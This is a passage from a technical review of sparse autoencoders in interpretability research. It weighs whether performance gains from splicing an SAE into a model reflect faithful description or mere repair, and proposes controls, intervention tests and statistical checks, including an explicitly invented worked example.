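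SAE features have also transferred well between regions in satellite data. *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (2026) took one feature for corn and one for soy from an SAE trained on Iowa, and used them to identify crops in 100 areas of the US Corn Belt. With fixed thresholds, the corn feature did better than the best single entry of the raw vectors in 71 areas, and the soy feature did better in 98. This comparison does not include a classifier trained on the whole raw vector, the baseline that SAEs failed to beat in Kantamneni's study.

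### Denoising steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards some behaviour. A simple way to find one is to subtract the average activation on texts without the behaviour from the average on texts with it. The difference can also include unrelated patterns, such as punctuation, and an SAE might remove these patterns.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, report that an SAE raised steering success rates by 4 to 16 percentage points across six concepts. One concept was sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The method starts by giving each feature a score based on the labelled texts:

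$$s_j=\frac{|\bar f_j^{+}-\bar f_j^{-}|}{\sigma_{j,+}^2+\sigma_{j,-}^2}$$

Each feature's score is the difference between its average strengths on the two sets of texts, divided by the sum of its variances within each set. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the highest-scoring features by 10 to 100 and left the others unchanged. They then decoded the result, added the SAE error back, and calculated the steering vector from the resulting activations.

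The method therefore amplifies chosen features and discards nothing, whereas splicing discards the SAE error. A gain from this method does not show that SAE reconstructions are cleaner than the original activations.

The labels may also explain the gain. The ordinary steering vectors used the same labels, but only the SAE method used them a second time to decide which features to amplify. Discriminant analysis, an old statistical method, weights raw coordinates by much the same ratio without an SAE. A fairer test would compare the SAE method with one that amplifies raw coordinates chosen in the same way.

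*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) made this kind of comparison for detecting labels. It used the labels to select features from an SAE, and used the same procedure to select coordinates from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which involves no sparsity. The SVD coordinates scored higher in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18 AUC. Detecting a label and steering a model are different tasks, but this result makes it less likely that sparsity explains the steering gains.

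The gains are uncertain because Zhao and colleagues tested each concept on only 50 prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE method did better in all 12 comparisons, though in one the gain was only 2 points, or one prompt. On Gemma 2 2B, it did better in seven comparisons, the same in four and worse in one. With Llama, they also tried 35 combinations of how many features to amplify and by how much. A success rate of 20% on 50 prompts has a standard error of almost 6 points, so choosing the best combination on the same prompts could produce a gain of several points by chance.

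A related method shows the separate effects of removing and adding features. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for Llama 3 8B from only 50 pairs of examples. A language model read descriptions of the SAE's features and judged which were relevant to the intended behaviour. On average, it rejected 104 features and kept about 8.

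Subtracting the rejected features raised the average success rate from 45.6% to 49.2%, or nine more successes in 250 prompts. Adding relevant features that the examples had missed raised it to 52.8%, and doing both raised it to 56.4%. Most of the gain came from adding information, and even the removal relied on the language model to interpret the feature descriptions. The SAE helped here because its features had readable descriptions, which is a different advantage from removing noise.

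### Choosing where to edit a model

Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, used SAEs to choose which layers of a model to edit. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 3,865 number theory problems and recorded how each weight changed. They then scored each layer by its most specialised SAE feature, the one whose average strength on number theory was highest relative to other kinds of mathematics. Finally, they applied the weight changes, scaled by 0.8, only in the 14 highest-scoring of the model's 34 layers.

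| Edit | Number theory accuracy | Subjects significantly improved, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | – |
| All 34 layers | 30.0% | 0 |
| 14 chosen layers, filtered through SAE directions | 33.9% | 0 |
| 14 chosen layers, unfiltered | 39.4% | 5 |

The unfiltered edit did better in all seven subjects than the edit that kept only the part of the weight changes along number theory features. Filtering might have helped if the weight changes were a mixture of useful learning and noise. Lei and colleagues conclude that SAEs can show where to edit a model but should not filter the edit.

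The experiment does not show that SAE directions are worse than others. Filtering kept only 2% to 3.5% of the size of the weight changes, so the filtered edit may have failed simply because it was small. Lei and colleagues describe these filtered edits as "rank-3", which suggests that filtering kept three directions. Three random directions out of the 2,560 in this model would keep about √(3/2560), or 3.4%, of the size. Comparing the filtered edit with random directions, and with an unfiltered edit shrunk to the same size, would show whether it failed because of its size or its directions. SAE directions may also not suit weight changes, because the SAE learns them from activations.

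The evidence that SAEs choose layers well is stronger but still limited. A hand-picked block of middle layers also significantly improved performance on number theory and two other subjects. Raising the layer-selection threshold from 4.0 to 4.5 removed all the significant gains.

### Do SAEs add anything to ordinary regularisation?

The baselines in Kantamneni's study already included regularisers. Logistic regression on raw activations used a penalty that shrinks its weights, with the penalty's strength tuned on validation data for each task. An SAE's sparsity was fixed before anyone chose the task. The results therefore show that SAE features add little to a regulariser suited to the task, not that regularisation is useless.

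This is compatible with small gains from splicing. If the SAEs helped PatchTST only by weakening its activations, a classifier trained from scratch could learn the same correction, and the SAE's advantage would disappear. To test this, researchers could retrain PatchTST's output layer twice, once on the original activations and once on the SAE reconstructions, using the same weight penalty. If the gain disappears, the SAE was only compensating for a poorly fitted layer.

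Kantamneni's study also leaves the main claim about denoising partly untested. Flipping labels or removing examples makes a classifier harder to train, but does not add noise to the activations. A more direct test would corrupt the inputs, for example with typos in text or sensor errors in a time series, and measure whether the reconstructions are closer to the clean activations than the corrupted activations are.

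Failing to beat the baselines does not prove that the SAE features are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over raw activations. They suggest repeating the test on models trained to play board games, where researchers know more about which features the model should have.

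## How can a faithful reconstruction be told from a repair?

When a spliced model outperforms the original, the SAE has changed the model's behaviour, so its reconstruction is at least partly a repair. The SAE's features may still describe the part of the computation it kept. Researchers can check this by trying to reproduce the gain without a learned dictionary, by comparing the two models' outputs on each input, and by changing individual features to see whether the model responds as their descriptions predict.

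### Can a simpler change produce the same gain?

A gain is evidence for the SAE's features only if simpler changes to the activations cannot match it. The table lists six changes to try.

| Control | What to do | What a matching gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Set the activation to zero | The activation did harm, and the SAE passed on less of it |
| Mean replacement | Use the same average activation for every input | The average is useful, but the variation around it is not |
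| Uniform scaling | Pull every activation towards the mean by the same percentage | The later layers react too strongly to the activation |
| Principal components | Keep only the directions with the most variance | Sparse features are unnecessary |
| Random dictionary | Fix the decoder at random and train the encoder | The learned directions do not matter |
| Random change | Add a random vector as long as the SAE error | What the SAE removed does not matter |

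Deleting a block is a poor substitute for testing scaled-down versions of it. In PatchTST, deleting the feed-forward block explained one of the gains on ETTh2 but not another, which a mild weakening could still explain. For a fair comparison, researchers should choose the amount of scaling on validation data, not test data.

PatchTST's smallest ETTm2 SAE has 16 features, so 16 principal components are a natural match. They will reconstruct the activations they were fitted to at least as well as the SAE does, because no 16-dimensional reconstruction has a lower squared error. An SAE with thousands of features has no such match, so it is better to choose the number of components that explain as much variance as the SAE does.

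A random dictionary is a necessary control because SAEs with nearly random decoders scored close to fully trained ones on several tests by Korznikov and colleagues. A completely fixed decoder is a cleaner control than one that training can adjust slightly, but it reconstructs less well, so researchers should allow it more active features until it explains as much variance as the SAE.

The last control depends on how researchers draw the random vectors. Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in an earlier baseline, which moved each activation towards another one. This subtracts part of the original activation, and it changed GPT-2's output more than moving along the difference between two unrelated activations did. Moving along that difference is a fairer baseline, because an SAE error does not have to contain the original activation. If the SAE improves the model more than any of 100 such changes,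 the direction of its error probably matters.

If a control improves the model as much as the SAE does, the SAE is a repair that a simpler method could have made. If no control does, the SAE may be either a good description of the model or a more elaborate repair.

### Does the spliced model repeat the original's mistakes?

A spliced model can agree with the original on most answers and still correct some of its mistakes. Suppose the original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the spliced model repeats 690 of those correct answers and 260 of the 300 wrong ones. Overall agreement is 95%, but the spliced model repeats only 87% of the mistakes. If it answers 20 of the other 40 questions correctly, accuracy rises from 70% to 71%.

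Low agreement on mistakes does not prove that the SAE targets them. Models are usually less certain when they are wrong, so almost any disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. The random changes described above give a baseline for agreement on mistakes. Agreement well below that baseline suggests repair, while near-perfect agreement on both right and wrong answers suggests description.

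*ScopeSAE* reports a similar comparison for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where splicing in the SAE lowered the loss by 0.20 nats. The loss fell by 0.44 nats on tokens where the original model's top prediction was right and rose by 0.14 nats where it was wrong. On average, the SAE therefore made the model more confident in its existing predictions rather than correcting its mistakes.

Multiplying all of a model's final scores by a constant above 1 also makes the model more confident, without any dictionary. *ScopeSAE* does not appear to include this control. The choice of layer did not leak the right answer, since using the model's own top guess gave a gain of 0.206 nats, close to the 0.197 from using the true next token.

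The gain came with a large departure from the original model. The SAE's published KL divergence is 495, more than four times the 109 of an ordinary TopK SAE, which raised the loss by 0.10. These figures are probably so high because the code sums the divergence over texts of 512 tokens, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.21 nats per token.

The improvement also appeared in three other models and was as large as 1.15 nats in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which roughly triples the typical probability of the correct token. All four models had been tuned to follow instructions but were tested on ordinary web text, so they may have had more room to improve than usual. The SAEs were trained on the same kind of text and could have adapted the models to it.

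A further experiment trained the decoder to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's, with the encoder unchanged. The divergence fell from 495 to 98, but the 0.20-nat improvement became a 0.07-nat deterioration. *ScopeSAE* treats this as evidence that its way of choosing layers caused the improvement. The result more directly shows that the improvement depended on departing from the original model, which is evidence of repair rather than faithful reconstruction.

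### Adding the SAE error back in steps

Researchers can also restore only part of the SAE error. With e for the SAE error and β for the share to restore, the activation becomes

$$x_\beta=\hat{x}+\beta e$$

Here β = 0 gives the spliced model and β = 1 gives the original. For a forecasting model whose later steps are linear, the mean squared error is a parabola in β. If splicing improves the forecasts, its lowest point must be at β < ½.

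The position of the lowest point shows whether the SAE removed too much. If the error is only harmful noise, leaving all of it out is best, so the lowest point is at zero. If the lowest point is at 0.45, restoring 45% of the error would triple the gain, and the SAE must have discarded useful information along with whatever was harmful.

*ScopeSAE* splits the SAE's error into two parts before adding them back. One part lies along the direction in which the probability of the true next token rises fastest, and the other is perpendicular to it. With neither part restored, the loss was 3.78. As each part was restored in steps of 25%, the loss changed steadily, rising to 4.11 with the perpendicular part and falling to 3.67 with the other. The SAE had therefore removed something useful as well as something harmful. But splitting the error this way requires knowing the true next token, so the result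 does not show that the model treats the perpendicular part as noise.

In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, Engels and colleagues lowered the loss by restoring either the linear or the nonlinear part of an ordinary SAE's error.

Researchers should also plot the KL divergence from the original model at each step. Lee and Heimersheim did this for changes up to 101 units long in GPT-2, where two real activations are about 82 units apart on average. If an SAE's error is short enough to lie in the flat region around an activation, close agreement with the original model is weak evidence for the SAE's features, because many other small changes would also have had little effect on the output.

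### Changing a variable inside the model

Two systems can give the same output for every ordinary input and still work differently. Suppose both take two numbers, a and b, and return 2a + 2b. The first stores the sum of the numbers and doubles it. The second also stores the sum but never uses it, and instead doubles each number separately and adds the results. For the inputs 1 and 2, both store 3 and return 6.

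If we replace the stored 3 with 9, the value it would have had for the inputs 4 and 5, the first system returns 18, but the second still returns 6. This test, called an interchange intervention, copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. It shows that only the first system uses the stored sum.

Causal abstraction is a theory that turns this idea into a definition of a good explanation. It compares a network with a simpler model that is supposed to explain it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the requirement as

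$$\tau\big(\mathrm{State}(\mathcal{M}_L,x,\omega(i))\big)\approx \mathrm{State}(\mathcal{M}_H,x,i)$$

Here M_L is the network, M_H is the explanation, x is an input, and i is a change to one of the explanation's variables. The map ω translates that change into a change inside the network, and τ translates the resulting activations back into the explanation's variables. The explanation is faithful if the two sides match for many inputs and changes.

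Suppose researchers think one SAE feature represents a speaker's nationality. They can copy the feature's activation from a text about a French speaker into a text about a German one. The model should then predict that the speaker will use French, while its other predictions stay the same. They should run the test twice, once in the spliced model and once in the original with the SAE error kept. If both runs give the expected result, the feature probably describes the original model, but if only the spliced model does, the feature describes the repaired version.

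### How many interventions are enough?

An intervention test usually averages a score over many inputs and changes, so its result depends on which changes researchers choose. Asiaee gives the example of swapping each variable with probability 0.1 or 0.5. The test at 0.5 is much harsher, and a reconstruction that passes at 0.1 may still fail it. Researchers therefore need to state the distribution of changes along with the score.

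They also need enough tests. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives the number n needed to estimate the average to within ±ε with a confidence of 1 − δ:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes 738 tests and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. These figures are valid only if researchers fix the number of tests in advance. People often look at the results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems good enough, which makes a lucky result more likely.

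Asiaee's method uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop testing. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests. Researchers can also focus their tests on cases where the explanation seems to fail, then weight the results so that the average still applies to the original distribution.

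Asiaee applied the method to networks that recognise handwritten digits and to circuits in GPT-2 Small. It certified some explanations as highly faithful and showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. But a certificate covers only sampling error, so it cannot correct a poor choice of interventions or a wrong translation between the network and the explanation.

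### When a score prefers the worse explanation

Interventions can also distort the test. To score a circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the network, which gives the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. A circuit may score well because it still works on those inputs rather than because it describes the model more accurately.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked for this problem in pairs of circuits of equal size. They ranked each pair by KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model, including its wrong answers. For one of the four language-model tasks, comparing years, they measured correctness instead. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on the second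 measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

For hand-edited circuits on the year task, the KL score ranked 4.4% of pairs wrongly when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and 53.4% when they were zeros. Among the pairs ranked wrongly with zeros, the higher-ranked circuit was on average about 26 percentage points less accurate on the second set of prompts.

Geng and colleagues then restored some of the full model's signals in 100 selected cases where the wrong ranking had persisted. This reversed the ranking in 96 of them, so the altered inputs contributed to those wrong rankings. Because the cases were not a random sample, the figure does not show how often altered inputs contribute in general. KL divergence and answer agreement would also rank some pairs differently even without any distortion, because a small change in probabilities can switch the top answer while a larger one can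 leave it the same.

Splicing creates a similar problem because the later layers receive reconstructions they did not encounter in training. If one SAE gives a lower loss than another, its reconstructions may just disrupt the later layers less. The effect of using zeros is also a reason to include mean replacement among the controls rather than rely on deletion alone.

### A replacement that memorises

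*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of a replacement that produces the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two ReLU neurons for each number. Olah trained a transcoder to predict the network's output from its input. The transcoder normally found the correct mechanism.

Olah then made one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer, although the network treats the input like any other. The correct mechanism uses three active features for this input and memorising uses one, so the sparsity penalty favours memorising. Such a feature appeared even when the repeated input made up only 5% of the data.

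A simplified version shows how to detect the difference by changing one number in the input. Suppose the feature has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated input, it gives the correct answer, (1, 1, 1). If we lower the first number to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it adds the same amount to all three outputs.

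The Jacobian is a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's. This removed the memorising feature, but some of the other features were still slightly rotated. Olah calls the work very preliminary and warns that a perfect match may be undesirable in real models, where interference also affects the Jacobian.

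Transcoders that predict several layers at once can fail in another way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with a known circuit, they can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that matches the outputs but omits the intermediate steps.

Olah considers this danger smaller for SAEs, because an SAE describes what an activation contains rather than replacing a computation. This argument is weaker when splicing in the SAE improves the model, because the SAE is then doing something useful that the original model did not do. The original model passes the activation on unchanged, so a small change in any direction reaches the later layers. An SAE with 32 active features can pass on small changes in at most 32 directions, unless the change switches a feature on or off. Researchers can test for this loss of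 directions by changing an earlier layer slightly and comparing how the original and spliced models respond.

### Removing parts in any combination

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for an explanation of a model's weights. They split the 24 weight matrices of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into pieces that each read one direction in the input and write one direction in the output. About 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

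If a decomposition is faithful, researchers should be able to remove any combination of the unneeded pieces without changing the output. Removing them all at once is a weaker test, because two pieces can have opposite effects that cancel. Removing both then changes nothing, so they seem irrelevant, but removing either one alone changes the output.

| Pieces kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
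| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Needed pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 |
| Only the needed pieces, under four definitions of "needed" | 2.94 to 3.02 |

None of these versions improved on the original. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction "necessary (though not sufficient)" for a decomposition to match the model's mechanisms, and their results show why. They used an optimiser to search for the combinations of unneeded pieces whose removal did the most damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. The decomposition worked fairly well for typical removals but failed badly for the worst ones. They add that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable.

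The same idea applies to the SAE error. Splicing removes all of the error at once, which can hide parts whose effects cancel. Researchers could instead restore the error at randomly chosen tokens or along randomly chosen directions. If the outputs stay close to the original model's every time, the error is probably irrelevant. If performance rises in some trials and falls in others, the overall gain is the net result of several larger effects, and it would be wrong to call the error noise.

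### Preserving chosen readouts

Reconstruction error does not show which information an SAE has kept. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different readouts, which are linear formulas that predict a property from the activations. In Deshpande's example, one reconstruction changes the predictions for one property and leaves those for another intact, while the second does the reverse.

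Deshpande measures the difference by fitting one set of formulas to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then comparing their predictions. If the rows of X are n activations, a single matrix turns any list of target values into the predictions of the best formula:

$$K_X=X\,(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Deshpande's SAEs are trained both to reconstruct the original activations and to keep this matrix nearly the same for the reconstructions as for the originals. In GPT-2 Small, adding the second goal reduced the difference in predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs, without increasing the reconstruction error.

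The new SAEs were, however, worse at preserving GPT-2's ability to work out who receives something in a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In a single pair of SAEs for a Pythia model, the new one was also no better at detecting concepts from a few features.

Newly fitted formulas can adapt to the reconstruction, but the later layers of a network cannot. For example, rotating all the activations leaves K_X exactly the same, but later layers with fixed weights could not use the rotated activations. Splicing has the opposite weakness, since a gain may depend on a quirk of those fixed layers. A gain that appears both with newly fitted formulas and with splicing is stronger evidence that the SAE removed noise than a gain in only one of these tests.

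Deshpande's method also lets researchers choose which readouts to protect. On artificial data, protecting a chosen family of readouts reduced the typical difference in its predictions by 25.3%. Deshpande did not test this, but researchers studying a gain could protect readouts that predict the original model's mistakes. If the gain then disappears, the ordinary SAE had probably improved the model by removing information that led to those mistakes.

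### A worked example with a gain of 0.5%

Suppose an SAE lowers a forecasting network's mean squared error by 0.5%, from 0.400 to 0.398. The results in this example are invented, and the calculations assume that the steps after the SAE are linear.

1. Check that the gain is not chance. Liu and Xie choose their SAE's settings on validation data, retrain it with three random seeds and score each version once on the test data. Researchers can do the same and also retrain the network. If five networks have an average gain of 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the standard error is about 0.13%, so the gain is probably real.
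2. Run the controls. Deletion raises the error by 6%, mean replacement by 2% and random changes by 1%, while a random dictionary leaves it the same. Principal components lower the error by 0.2% and uniform scaling lowers it by 0.3%. More than half of the gain therefore needs no dictionary.
3. Compare the forecasts. The mean squared difference between the two models' forecasts is 0.004. The smallest difference that could produce this gain is about 0.0000025, so the SAE changed the forecasts far more than it had to. The correlation between its changes and the original model's errors is only 0.075.
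4. Add the SAE error back. Restoring a quarter of it lowers the forecast error further, to 0.39775, and restoring half brings it back to 0.398. The SAE removed too much.
5. Add the SAE error from a different, randomly chosen input instead. The forecast error rises to 0.402, compared with 0.400 when each input gets its own SAE error back. Each input's own SAE error therefore contained some useful information about that input.
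6. Retrain the SAE to match the original forecasts. The difference between the forecasts shrinks, and the gain falls to 0.1%. Most of it depended on departing from the original model.
7. Intervene on the features. In 738 swaps between inputs, the original network responds as the features' descriptions predict 62% of the time. With a random dictionary and descriptions written in the same way, the figure is 58%. Each figure has a margin of about 5 points, so the learned features have no clear advantage.

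The SAE in this example is mainly a repair. Uniform scaling reproduces much of its gain, its error contains useful information, and its features are not clearly better than random ones at predicting the network's behaviour.

The results would have favoured description if none of the controls had matched the gain, the forecasts had differed only slightly, and restoring any of the SAE error had made the forecasts worse. Changing the learned features would also have affected the original network as predicted much more often than changing random ones. Even then, a full description would have to mention the discarded error, because it is part of the original model.

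Researchers have already used most of these tests, but often on SAEs that did not improve the model.

| Test | Published example | Did splicing improve the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Yıldırım, PatchTST | In about half of the settings |
| Mean replacement | Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gemma-7B | Yes, at one site |
| Random dictionary | Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B | No gain reported |
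| Random changes of matched length | Lee and Heimersheim, GPT-2 Small | No gain reported |
| Separate scores for right and wrong guesses | *ScopeSAE*, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes |
| SAE error added back in steps | *ScopeSAE*, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes |
| Retraining to match the original's outputs | *ScopeSAE*, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes, but not after retraining |
| Changing features to alter one fact | Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | No gain reported |

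No one appears to have applied these tests together to a single gain, or to have checked whether uniform scaling or principal components could reproduce that gain. Starting with PatchTST would take little compute, because both the network and its SAEs are small enough to retrain many times.
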